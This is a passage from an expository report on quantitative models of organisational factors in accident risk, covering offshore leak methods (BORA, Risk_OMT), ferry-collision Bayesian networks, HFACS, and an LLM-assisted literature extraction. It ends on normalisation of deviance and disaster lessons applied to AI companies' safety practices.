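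Different groups can choose quite different weights. For the mistake of leaving a valve in the wrong position, competence and time pressure had weights of 0.36 each in the first case study, and communication had zero. In the second, competence and time pressure had 0.13 each and communication had 0.17, the joint highest. A manager using the first set would spend money on training and a slower schedule, while one using the second would put communication and work practice first. The project aimed to publish default weights but couldn't get access to enough platforms.

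For the grades, the second case study tried four sources separately on the same platform:

- The regulator's questionnaire for offshore workers led to only small adjustments. The platform may have been close to average, or the questions may not have captured the differences.
- A panel that included two or three operations staff agreed easily but never gave a grade below D. After weighting, every adjustment factor was 1 or lower, meaning that the platform was average or better for every error. Its leak record was worse than average.
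- Technical safety audits had the most relevant material. The analyst still had to choose which statements in the audit reports mattered and how much.
- Accident investigations were too few to support firm conclusions.

Haugen and colleagues suspect that the panel may have been too optimistic. A platform can also have more leaks than average because it has more equipment or does more maintenance, and leaks are so rare that a single platform's record depends heavily on luck. Even so, people who work on a platform have obvious reasons not to give it an F, and defining the grades by specific, checkable conditions would make it harder for them to avoid giving one.

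The team recommended combining audits with expert judgement. They based this on how much relevant information each source contained and how efficiently they could collect it, not on how well the resulting grades predict leaks. Similarly, Sklet, Vinnem and Aven (2006), in *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release)*, concluded from a case study that the method was useful for analysing the effects of barriers and platform conditions. Showing that the calculated effects are right would require comparing them with later leaks.

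### What Risk_OMT changes

BORA treats the grades as known and puts all the factors on one level. Its successor, Risk_OMT (for organisational, human and technical factors), changes both. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) sets out the mathematics.

Level 1 contains the factors that directly affect an error, such as time pressure and technical documentation. Each has one parent on level 2, which represents management. The parent of time pressure is management of tasks, and the parent of documentation is management of information. The two levels form a Bayesian network, with separate versions for mistakes of judgement, slips and deliberate violations. Ordinary fault and event trees then calculate the leak frequency, as in BORA. Vatn also describes a version that puts everything in one large network.

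A grade in Risk_OMT is an observation of the factor's true condition, and the observation may be wrong. Vatn places the true condition on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), where an A is 1/12, a C is 5/12 and an F is 11/12. The analyst decides how far a grade is likely to be from the truth and expresses this as a variance, V. A grade s then counts as much as

n = s(1 − s) / V

trials of a yes-or-no experiment. Before seeing the grade, the analyst has a vague belief centred on 0.5 and worth one trial. Afterwards, the expected condition is (0.5 + ns) / (1 + n).

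The model lets the analyst give an unreliable source less weight without ignoring it. Suppose a platform gets an F for supervision. If the F comes from a survey whose grades are typically off by 0.2, the grade counts as about 2 trials, and the expected condition is 0.77, roughly an E. If it comes from an audit whose grades are typically off by 0.05, it counts as about 31 trials, and the expected condition is 0.90, nearly an F.

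Uncertainty about a factor can also raise the estimated risk. Suppose an error depends on a single factor, and the analyst can't tell whether its multiplier is 5 or 0.2. In BORA, the analyst might score the factor C, which has a multiplier of 1. But if the two values are equally likely, the average multiplier is 2.6. An organisation that nobody has examined closely can therefore have a higher estimated risk than one that examiners have found to be average.

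Vatn also lets Risk_OMT add a penalty when two or three chosen factors are all worse than average. In BORA's weighted sum, by contrast, poor training has the same effect whether supervision is good or bad. Risk_OMT has no matching bonus for several good factors, so the adjustment is deliberately pessimistic.

### When the same people plan and check

Using ordinary fault trees has a cost. The analyst averages each error's probability before multiplying, the same shortcut that underestimated the risk of two barriers under shared oversight. To allow for links between errors, Vatn adds a separate common-cause term. For a planning error with probability p and a failure to catch it with probability c, the chance that both happen is approximately

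p × c + β × min(p, c)

where β measures how strongly the two are linked. It starts at 0.05 for most kinds of error and rises or falls with four conditions: how close together in time the tasks are, whether the same people do them, stress, and complexity. Having the same crew multiplies β by 3 and having a different crew divides it by 3.

Suppose planners make an error in 1 percent of jobs and the check misses 10 percent of errors. If the two failures were independent, an error would get through in 0.1 percent of jobs. If the same crew plans and checks at about the same time, with moderate stress and complexity, β is 0.3 and an error gets through in 0.4 percent of jobs. With a different crew checking, β is 0.033 and the rate falls to 0.13 percent. In this example, almost all the benefit of an independent check comes from using a different crew.

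The factor of 3 for the crew is again a judgement. Vatn drew on a review of methods for human reliability analysis, and those methods differ on which conditions matter and how much. He chose weaker links than the literature suggests because the errors he modelled happen in routine work rather than during an emergency.

### Which parameters the data can settle

Risk_OMT needs two variances for each level 1 factor, one for how inaccurate its grade is and one for how loosely the factor follows its parent on level 2. Suppose platforms with good task management often get poor grades for time pressure. Either the grades are inaccurate or task management has little influence on time pressure. Vatn shows that we can estimate only the sum of the two variances from the grades, so both explanations fit equally well. If no other information is available, he suggests assuming that the variance for grade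 inaccuracy is a quarter of the other.

This assumption affects what the model implies about management. Better task management should reduce time pressure considerably if most of the mismatch is measurement error, but much less if most of it is real. More grades of the same kind wouldn't settle which is true, but having two independent teams grade the same platform would help, because the differences between their grades would show how inaccurate grading is.

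The weights and the limits on the probability are easier to estimate in principle. An analyst who knows how many times crews on each platform did a job and how often they got it wrong can regress the error rate on the grades. But Haugen and colleagues found it difficult even to get the number of jobs. They had figures for one large platform, Statfjord B, where crews worked on depressurised equipment 448 times in a year. At an error rate of 0.003 per job, that would produce one or two errors a year, far too few to separate the effects of six factors.

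Haugen and colleagues gave a similar reason for treating dependence between factors simply. They argued that if nobody knows how organisational factors influence one another, a sophisticated model of that influence isn't worth much effort. This is a reasonable objection to Risk_OMT's second level, but it applies less to the uncertainty about grades, which exists whether or not the analyst models it.

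### Do surveys predict leaks?

The models assume that an organisation with worse scores will have more accidents. Researchers have tested this mainly with safety climate surveys, which ask employees how they see safety policies, procedures and practices. Norway has unusually good data for such tests because its regulator, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, surveys all offshore and onshore petroleum workers every other year and also publishes the number of leaks.

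*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared the survey answers of 2,188 employees of one oil and gas company with the leaks on its 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse scores had more leaks in both the 12 months before the survey and the 12 months after it. The scores explained more of the variation in leaks after the survey than technical indicators did.

Leaks before the survey may have lowered the scores, because people who have just lived through a leak may think less of their employer's safety practices. Leaks after the survey can't have influenced the answers, but some platforms may leak year after year because of old or awkward equipment, and their crews would give low scores for the same reason. To show that the survey adds information, an analyst would have to check whether the scores improve a forecast based on the previous year's leaks.

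The number of installations also limits what such a study can detect. Each installation provides one data point, however many employees answer. With 28 points, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the study could easily miss a real but weaker relationship.

Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues tested whether safety climate and psychosocial conditions predict leaks and acute spills, using a much larger set of answers from 49,500 respondents in eight surveys between 2001 and 2015. They found only "some support" for this. Kvalheim (2017) used 31,350 responses from the regulator's surveys to study whether safety climate predicts compliance with safety rules. Compliance may be part of the path from climate to accidents, but it is not a measure of accidents.

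*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) matched survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer with records of spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. The significant correlations were between −0.26 and −0.44, and better scores went with fewer incidents. A correlation of −0.4 means the score accounts for 16 percent of the variation in incidents between sites.

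Payne and colleagues correlated 12 survey items with three kinds of incident at four levels of severity, before and after the survey, and most of the 288 correlations were not significant. Fifteen were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 14. However, about half of the chance results would have had the wrong sign, and all 15 had the expected one. They also involved only three of the 12 items: good housekeeping (nine correlations), prompt correction of safety problems (five) and prevention of backlogs (one). That pattern suggests a real relationship for at least the first two. Only five of the 15 concerned incidents after the survey, so the evidence that the survey predicts incidents is weaker than the total suggests.

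Housekeeping may be a good predictor without being an important cause. A tidy site could be one whose managers pay attention to everything, in which case ordering staff to tidy up would improve the score without preventing many fires. In the BORA case studies, neither group gave tidiness any weight for misplaced valves. The two groups of researchers were answering different questions, since BORA needs to identify causes, while a survey can be useful even if it measures only indicators.

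Incidents showed no relationship with the survey items closest to oversight, which covered whether managers focus on process safety in audits and whether operators may shut equipment down. Payne and colleagues point out that the company had a strong safety record and that nearly everyone rated these items highly. The answers therefore varied too little to predict differences between sites.

Research on injuries in other industries is consistent with the positive results. *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne and colleagues, 2023) notes that most studies compare a safety climate survey with injuries or behaviour from an earlier period, but that several meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) also support using safety climate to predict later safety behaviour. For injuries, it cites a meta-analysis by Beus and others, which found that safety climate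 was slightly more closely related to past incidents than to future ones.

### From small incidents to major accidents

The accidents a company cares most about are too rare to study this way. Payne and colleagues had to leave out the most serious class of incident, which included property damage above $150,000, because there were so few. They suggest that survey items with no relationship to small incidents might still matter for severe ones. The opposite is also possible, and their data can't rule out either.

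Gas leaks are a better guide to major accidents than minor injuries are, because a leak is the first step in the accident itself. A worker who trips on a staircase has had an injury that no further failure would turn into an explosion. For a leak, the chain is

P(explosion) = P(leak) × P(ignition | leak) × P(later barriers fail | leak and ignition)

A survey that predicts leaks gives information about the first term. If the same weak management also neglects gas detectors and shutdown valves, the difference in explosion risk between a good platform and a bad one will be larger than the difference in leaks. But if a separate, well-run team looks after those systems, the platform with more leaks may still be reliably protected against an explosion. An analyst has to inspect and test the detectors and valves to find out which.

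## A Bayesian network of ferry collisions built from expert judgement

The offshore methods grade the conditions on a single platform. A ship's safety also depends on organisations other than the company that runs it, such as the yard that built it, the ports it uses and the bodies that write its rules. In *A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis*, Trucco, Cagno and colleagues (2008) put all of these into one Bayesian network. They used it to study how organisations affect the chance that a high-speed craft, such as a fast ferry, collides with another ship in open sea. The craft was still in preliminary design and had no record of its own, so six maritime risk experts supplied the network's conditional probabilities.

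### The actors and their duties

The team interviewed ship operators, shipyards and classification societies (bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them). From the interviews they identified five actors and listed what each one does or contributes:

| Actor | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | Crew training and staffing, maintenance, choice of course and speed, compliance with international rules |
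| Shipyard | Hull, propulsion, command and control systems, training of its own staff |
| Port | Traffic management, safety inspections, cargo handling |
| Regulators | Rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), classification rules |
| Environment | Visibility, sea state, traffic density |

They then turned these functions into variables and arrows. For example, "follow the planned course" became a variable for the quality of course information, with arrows from the crew's knowledge, the ship's position and the GPS.

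The interviews described an ideal in which everyone follows the rules. A list of official duties is a reasonable start, but it leaves out unofficial practices such as the shuttle technician spitting into the glue. The list also doesn't name commercial pressure, even though Trucco and colleagues cite the Zeebrugge ferry disaster as an accident in which competition had changed how people worked.

### How the network feeds the fault tree

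The fault tree for the collision came from a European research project called Safety at Speed. Trucco and colleagues linked the network to 64 of its basic events (the smallest failures in the tree), of which 38 were human errors and 26 were technical failures. Each link uses Bayes' rule. For a basic event E, such as an error by the helmsman, and a set of working conditions O,

P(E | O) = P(O | E) × P(E) / P(O)

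P(E) is the average probability of the error, from past data. P(O), which measures how common the conditions are, comes from the network. The experts provide P(O | E) by answering a question that runs backwards: given that a helmsman has made an error, how likely is it that these were the conditions at the time? Their answers add up to 100 percent:

| Crew knowledge | Position | GPS working | GPS out of order |
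| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Correct | 5% | 5% |
| High | Incorrect | 10% | 10% |
| Low | Correct | 15% | 15% |
| Low | Incorrect | 15% | 25% |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average probability of an error is 0.001, the best conditions hold 40 percent of the time, and the worst hold 2 percent. The probability of an error is then 0.05 × 0.001 / 0.40 = 0.000125 in the best conditions and 0.25 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.0125 in the worst, a hundred times higher.

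Trucco and colleagues argue that experts are more reliable when they judge how conditions raise or lower a known average than when they estimate the probability of a rare event with no starting figure. That is plausible, but experts can easily answer the backward question without noticing what their answer implies. In the top row of the table, they gave 5 percent whether or not the GPS was working. If a knowledgeable crew with a correct position has a broken GPS only 1 percent of the time, equal shares mean that an error is 99 times as likely when the GPS is broken. The experts may have meant that the GPS makes little difference to such a crew. An analyst can catch this kind of mismatch by converting the experts' answers into error probabilities and showing them the results.

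### Crew against rules

To find the most important events, the team kept only the combinations of failures that together made up at least 80 percent of the collision probability, which left 25 critical basic events. They ranked these events by the share of the collision probability that came from combinations containing each one. The shares overlap because a combination contains several events. The other ship's failure to keep clear was part of every combination. Confusion about the other ship's movements accounted for 62 percent, a breakdown in internal communication for 51 percent, and failure to use the radar for only about 0.15 percent.

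They then compared good and bad crews, and good and bad rules, in a "Mediterranean" setting with good weather and dense traffic and a "North Sea" setting with bad weather and light traffic. "Rules" covered the quality of the IMO's regulations and the operator's compliance with them. The crew affected the collision probability roughly ten times as much as the rules did, and its effect was larger in the North Sea setting. Better rules helped less when the crew was good.

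Much of this result follows from how the team drew the network. Crew performance influences all 25 critical events, so it was almost bound to have a large effect. One of the 25 is the other ship's failure to keep clear, which an operator can't prevent by training its own crew. The ranking may be right for the industry as a whole, which includes the crews of both ships, but it probably exaggerates what one company would gain. Trucco and colleagues did not compare the network's results with collision records.

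### How large the tables get

The helmsman's table has three factors and eight entries. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the general formula. If a variable has s_c states and its n parents have s₁, …, sₙ states, the number of probabilities to estimate is

N = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s_c − 1)

A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities. If all six variables have three states, such as good, average and poor, the number rises to 3⁵ × 2 = 486.

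Records rarely contain enough cases to fill such a table. If five bad conditions each occur independently on 10 percent of voyages, all five occur together on one voyage in 100,000. Experts can fill the gaps, but *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* observes that they are short of time and rarely keen to work through long lists. Trucco and colleagues suggest keeping only the most influential factors when more than three affect a basic event.

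The noisy-OR rule, which Pence and colleagues used for nuclear training, is another way to save work. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives a version that allows for causes missing from the model:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₀)

Here pᵢ is the probability of failure when cause i is the only one present, p₀ is the probability when no cause is present, and the product runs over the causes that are present. A model with five causes therefore needs six numbers instead of 32. If p₀ is 0.01 and each cause alone raises the probability to 0.05, all five together raise it to 0.19.

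Henrion tried the noisy-OR rule on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disease in apple trees. A plant pathologist had estimated that two causes of late growth would produce it with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 on their own, and 0.9 together. The rule gives 0.91 for the two together. For one symptom with 18 table entries, the rule needed only five numbers, and its largest difference from the pathologist's own estimates was 0.15. An error of that size may not matter when the probabilities are around one half, but it is 15 times an accident probability of 0.01.

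Noisy-OR treats causes as acting separately, so it underestimates the risk when one safeguard backs up another. Suppose a crew misses an approaching ship 1 percent of the time. An inattentive lookout raises this to only 2 percent because the radar still works, and a broken radar raises it to only 2 percent because the lookout is still watching. Noisy-OR gives about 3 percent when both fail, although a crew with neither safeguard would probably miss most ships in the dark. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, looked for such combinations in records of events at nuclear plants. She calls them error contexts, meaning sets of factors that together raise the probability of human error more than their separate effects would. An analyst who suspects one should estimate the probability for that combination directly and use noisy-OR for the rest of the table.

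### Getting probabilities from experts

Bayesian networks often rely on expert judgement. Drury and colleagues cite a review of Bayesian networks for environmental risk in which 18 of 69 models took their probabilities from expert judgement alone, and another 41 combined it with data.

To build a network from the plant pathologist's judgement, for example, Henrion started from the diseases and asked what could cause each one and what evidence it would leave. Drawing the network took about a day. For each probability, the pathologist first chose a phrase, such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up", and then an approximate number. Sometimes the questions revealed a missing variable. Cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region were still related after allowing for the recorded weather, so Henrion added a variable for whether the region had actually suffered cold damage.

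With several experts, the analyst also has to stop the most confident one from deciding the result. Drury and colleagues describe three procedures:

- In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. If they still disagree, the analyst combines the answers mathematically.
- In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a discussion before anyone gives an estimate, and then guides the group towards a shared answer.
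- In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the evidence with the others and privately revises the estimate. The analyst then combines the final estimates.

Trucco and colleagues asked their six experts for the lowest and highest likelihood of each influence, repeated the questions until the answers converged, as in the Delphi method, and adjusted the results in further interviews. Convergence makes the tables easier to fill, but they can still be inaccurate because six experts can share the same mistaken belief. IDEA has the advantage of collecting private estimates first, which records how far apart the experts were before they talked.

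Modellers can check a finished network by trying it on cases. Henrion's pathologist wrote eight typical orchard scenarios, some easy and some with conflicting evidence. In some of them, the network's results differed from his own view of the value of fungicide, and after going through how it had reached them, he decided that he had been overestimating the treatment. This was a good test of consistency, but it couldn't show whether his probabilities were right, because the network was using them. Only a comparison with outcomes can show that, and rare accidents (including those involving AI, where the use of expert probabilities is also in dispute) provide few outcomes to compare.

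Analysts also vary each input to see which ones matter. In a chain of causes, Henrion shows, an error in the probability of a cause x changes the probability of its effect y by the size of the error times

P(y | x) − P(y | not x)

In the network with one arrow from oversight to a barrier, this difference is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Raising the probability of weak oversight from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore increases the barrier's failure probability by 0.009, from 0.028 to 0.037. This is a relative increase of about a third, and relative change is a more useful measure of errors about rare accidents.

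Reasoning from effect back to cause can magnify errors in the estimated probabilities, even in absolute terms. In one orchard case, the weather made regional cold damage 95 percent likely, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist put the chance of hearing no reports despite real damage at 0.025, which gave a 33 percent chance of damage in the network. If he had said 0.1, the result would have been 67 percent. Formal elicitation is expensive, so it makes sense to save it for estimates that affect the result this much and use rough ones elsewhere.

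### Hybrid Causal Logic

In the ferry model, crew performance is a common cause of all the critical events. The network contains the information needed to calculate their joint probabilities, but the analyst still has to multiply the events' probabilities within each state of the crew and then average across the states, as with the two barriers under shared oversight. Trucco and colleagues say that the network already supplies the joint probabilities and that no further calculation is necessary, but their formula updates one event at a time.

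Wang (2007), in *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, developed a way to automate this step and tried it on aviation. The method starts with an event sequence diagram, which is similar to an event tree, and adds fault trees for its events. Bayesian networks then model the human and organisational causes of the failures in those trees, and several failures can depend on the same network.

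In one of Wang's examples, an accident requires two failures, A and B, which share a cause that is present 1 percent of the time. When the cause is present, A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.4. Otherwise, each has a probability of 0.05. Overall, A has a probability of 0.0585 and B of 0.0535. Multiplying these as if the failures were independent gives 0.0031. Wang's procedure takes A first and then enters "A has failed" into the network as evidence. This raises the probability of the shared cause from 0.01 to 0.15, and that of B from 0.0535 to 0.104. The accident's probability is therefore 0.0585 × 0.104 = 0.0061, about twice the first answer.

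An analyst can use the same model to update the accident risk after an inspection. If an inspector finds that the shared cause is present, the accident's probability rises from 0.0061 to 0.36, and if it's absent, the probability falls to 0.0025. A fault tree alone has no place to enter such a finding. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2008) point out in *A PRA Software Platform for Hybrid Causal Logic Risk Models* that a fault tree's gates are also deterministic, so a given combination of inputs either always produces the failure or never does. Poor training makes a mistake more likely but not certain, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

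Wang's largest example concerns an aircraft that loses an engine. The fault tree includes causes such as birds, ice, fuel problems and broken turbines. A network of 52 variables covers maintenance, including audits, procedures, tools and technicians, and gives a probability of 0.057 for a maintenance-related engine failure. The other listed causes together have a probability of about 0.0002, so maintenance accounts for nearly all the calculated risk of hitting the ground, which is about 1.5 in 100,000.

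That balance isn't believable. If the figures are per flight, an engine would fail on about one flight in 17. The likely explanation is the link between the layers. The network's final variable is the airworthiness of an aircraft in service, and the model treats a bad result there as an engine failure, though an aircraft can fall short of airworthiness standards while its engines run well. Wang confirmed the software's results by converting the whole model into one Bayesian network and solving it with another program. This checked the arithmetic but couldn't have revealed that the link joins two variables that measure different things.

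### Prediction, diagnosis and intervention

An analyst can use a Bayesian network to predict an outcome or diagnose its cause whichever way the arrows point. The arrows need to be causal only when the analyst wants to estimate the effect of an intervention, such as better oversight. Drury and colleagues note that analysts often draw causal arrows for this reason.

An invented example with 1,000 shipping companies shows how a correlation between audits and accidents could mislead. Half the companies sail dangerous routes and half sail easy ones. The regulator concentrates on danger, so it frequently audits 400 of the companies on dangerous routes but only 100 of those on easy routes. On either kind of route, frequent audits cut accidents by a quarter:

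| Route | Audits | Companies | Chance of an accident in a year | Expected number with an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | Frequent | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| Dangerous | Rare | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Easy | Frequent | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Easy | Rare | 400 | 4% | 16 |

Of the 500 companies with frequent audits, 63 (12.6 percent) have an accident, compared with 36 (7.2 percent) of the 500 with rare audits. An insurer who knows only how often a company is audited should therefore charge the frequently audited ones more. An investigator can also use the table to diagnose an accident, since 80 of the 99 companies that have one (81 percent) sail a dangerous route. But a manager who concluded that audits cause accidents, and cancelled the audits, would make accidents more likely.

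To estimate the effect of a policy, the analyst has to keep the mix of routes as it is in the whole industry:

P(accident if all have frequent audits) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(accident | frequent audits, r)

where r is the type of route. This gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 9 percent. With rare audits for everyone, it is 12 percent. The ordinary prediction uses P(r | frequent audits) in place of P(r), so it mixes the effect of audits with the regulator's reasons for choosing whom to audit. If nobody had recorded the routes, the analyst couldn't make this correction, and collecting more companies' accident figures wouldn't help.

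Networks derived from event records have the same limitation. Groth used correlations between factors in nuclear event data to decide which ones to connect. Correlations show which factors tend to occur together, but analysts need other knowledge, such as which came first, to tell whether poor training led to a bad procedure or careless management produced both.

The ferry result could be misleading in a similar way. If well-run companies have both skilled crews and well-maintained equipment, experts who remember that skilled crews had fewer accidents may credit the crews with some of the equipment's benefit. An operator that acted on the network's numbers would then gain less from training than it expected. It could test this by randomly choosing which ships get the new training this year and which get it next year, then comparing the two groups' rates of navigation errors, which are far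 more frequent than collisions.

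## Lists of organisational factors and their adaptation to AI

Analysts who build a Bayesian network must choose its variables before estimating probabilities. The ferry team chose theirs by interviewing ship operators and shipyards. A ready-made list saves much of that work and makes analysts less likely to forget a factor, but it leaves out any factor its compilers didn't look for.

### The four levels of HFACS

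Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, liked Reason's Swiss cheese model but complained that it never defined the holes in terms an investigator could use. They developed their own system, HFACS, from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian bodies. The version in Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, has 19 categories on four levels:

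| Level | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe acts | Decision errors, skill-based errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, crew resource management (communication and teamwork), personal readiness, physical environment, technological environment |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations |
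| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, operational process |

The three organisational categories concern decisions by upper management:

- Resource management is how the company divides people, money and equipment between safety and on-time, cost-effective operation. It includes hiring, training, staffing and safety budgets.
- Organisational climate includes the chain of command, communication channels, formal accountability and policies, along with any unofficial rules that have replaced them.
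- Operational process includes the pace of work, quotas, incentives, written procedures and the company's oversight of its own risks.

The factor "operational process" is so broad that an investigator who chooses it may mean a bonus scheme, a missing instruction or a weak audit, which a company would fix in different ways.

Shappell and colleagues applied HFACS to 1,020 US commercial aviation accidents from 1990 to 2002 that involved an error by aircrew or supervisors. Skill-based errors appeared in 56.5 percent of them, operational process in 4.9 percent, and resource management and organisational climate in 0.4 percent each. The pilots who coded the accidents could only classify causes that the National Transportation Safety Board had already named, and Shappell and colleagues note that even well-meaning investigators often miss organisational influences. The low figures for organisational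 factors therefore don't show that the airlines were well run.

A complete list of causes still wouldn't show how much a factor raises the risk. By Bayes' rule,

P(accident | factor) / P(accident) = P(factor | accident) / P(factor)

The coding estimates P(factor | accident) at 0.049 for operational process. If 5 percent of all flights involve a flawed operational process, the flaw makes no difference to the risk. If only 0.5 percent do, flights with the flaw have about ten times the average risk. Analysts who code only accidents can't tell which is true.

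### How well analysts agree

Two pilots, each with about 16 hours of HFACS training, coded every accident separately. They agreed on more than 85 percent of the causes. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people picking categories at random, in roughly the proportions of the final results, would agree about 19 percent of the time, so 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. But the three organisational categories made up only 58 of about 2,200 entries in those results, so the pilots could have disagreed about all 58 and still reached 85 percent overall.

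Figures for individual categories are more informative. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, a study of 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, reports kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 across categories. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, avoided the problem of rare categories by asking 125 safety professionals to classify 95 real causes, five from each category. They concluded that HFACS is reliable, but their participants received causes that someone had already identified, and finding an organisational cause is probably harder than labelling it.

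HFACS also works reasonably well outside aviation. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, three trained analysts classified observations from heart operations with a kappa of about 0.64. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable agreement in most of them. Agreement was better when analysts had more training and kept close to the original categories, which suggests that anyone who rewrites the categories for AI should test agreement again. Two of the three reviewers created HFACS, so an independent review would be more convincing.

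### The UCLA map of 38 links

HFACS assigns factors to levels but doesn't specify which factors affect which others. Cheng, Tabibzadeh and colleagues at UCLA are trying to add those links. Their 2025 paper, *Identification and Conceptual Modeling for Organizational Factors Affecting Operational Safety*, compiles factors from the literature, groups them into behaviour, structure and processes, and suggests connecting them in a Bayesian network.

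Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh (2026), in *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors*, started their search for evidence with 19 factors, which are not the 19 HFACS categories, and 38 directed links that experts had chosen in advance. One link runs from leadership to group climate, and another from policy design to employee training. Since 19 factors allow 19 × 18 = 342 directed links, the experts had left out almost nine in ten before the search.

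The team then gave the language model GPT-5-mini the text of 266 publications from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. For each piece of evidence, the model had to return the name of the link, an excerpt from the publication and a reason the excerpt supported the link. It returned 1,538 instances, of which 1,482 (96.4 percent) were for links on the list of 38, and every link on the list had at least one instance.

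The 96.4 percent figure measures how well the model kept to the list, not how often it was right. In one case, the model cited an excerpt about how a faster process would help research keep up with new technology as evidence that policy design affects decisions. A human reviewer rejected that interpretation. Cheng and colleagues have not yet had people check all the excerpts. They chose GPT-5-mini after comparing three models on a single document, without a set of correct answers.

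### Why a count is not a causal strength

The most common link, from information exchange and coordination to decision-making, appeared in 116 excerpts. The link from training to knowledge and abilities appeared in 106, and the link from decision-making back to leadership appeared in only one. Cheng and colleagues warn that these numbers are not effect sizes or conditional probabilities. Several publications may repeat the same theory or cite the same original study, so 116 excerpts could come from far fewer independent findings. Researchers may also write more about how managers influence workers than about the reverse.

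The search also looked only for supporting evidence. Suppose 40 of 100 studies on one link find an effect, as do all 20 studies on another. The search would return 40 instances for the first link and 20 for the second, although the evidence for the second is much more consistent.

A well-established effect can be small. A hundred sound studies might show that poor training raises the chance of an error from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, while a single study shows that a missing alarm raises it from 1 to 50 percent. An analyst who treated the number of studies as a measure of effect size would spend the safety budget on training instead of the alarm.

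An analyst can still use the counts to decide where to look next, for example by doing a targeted search or interviewing experts about a link with only one instance. Cheng and colleagues have extended the method to fill in probability tables by looking for statements about particular states, such as inadequate training leading to insufficient knowledge, and for the direction and strength of each effect. They say experts also need to separate direct from indirect effects and deal with contradictory findings.

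### Normalisation of deviance

Researchers have also begun to make lists specifically for AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) bases its list on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. In normalisation of deviance, people repeatedly depart from a safety norm without disaster and gradually come to regard the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable.

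Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms and argue that all of them are present at leading AI companies:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to slow down. Companies compete with each other, and governments treat AI as a national contest, so a safety test that might delay a release becomes unwelcome.
- False assurance from prior success occurs when people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. AI companies can draw this assurance from benchmark scores and earlier releases that caused no visible catastrophe.
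- Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it. A safety team's findings may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens when overseers come to rely on the organisation they oversee. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for certifying the 737 MAX, and AI companies largely define and run their own safety evaluations.

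The absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety, though Barkett and colleagues go further and call the inference logically invalid. In the network with one arrow, each success lowered the probability of weak oversight only slightly. But when a shuttle returned safely with an eroded seal, the damage should have raised NASA's estimate of the risk. A company's record with one AI model is also only limited evidence about a more capable successor.

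The paper's three case studies, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, all ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases therefore can't show how often these mechanisms lead to disaster. That would require studying organisations that faced similar pressures and had no accident.

The evidence from AI companies is also ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could happen at a company whose standards are slipping or at one that is learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy changes follow competitors' moves or new safety information.

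An invented example shows how informative the timing could be. Suppose 60 percent of policy changes at a company with slipping standards come within a month of a rival's release, compared with 30 percent at a company that is learning. If four of a company's five changes do, the evidence favours slipping standards by a factor of

(0.6⁴ × 0.4) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 9

and an analyst who started out undecided would now be 90 percent confident of it. But if rivals release models so often that 55 percent of a learning company's changes also fall within a month of one, the factor is only 1.3 and the analyst's confidence is 56 percent. In a fast-moving industry, then, researchers would need to examine what each change says and the reasons for it as well as its date.

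### Six lessons from other disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws six "unlearned lessons" from a wider range of disasters. (AUC is a common measure of model accuracy.) It calls them poor risk perception, incentives, permanent rush cultures, no bad news, safe components that don't make a safe system, and "kick the can", which means pushing responsibility onto operators and users.

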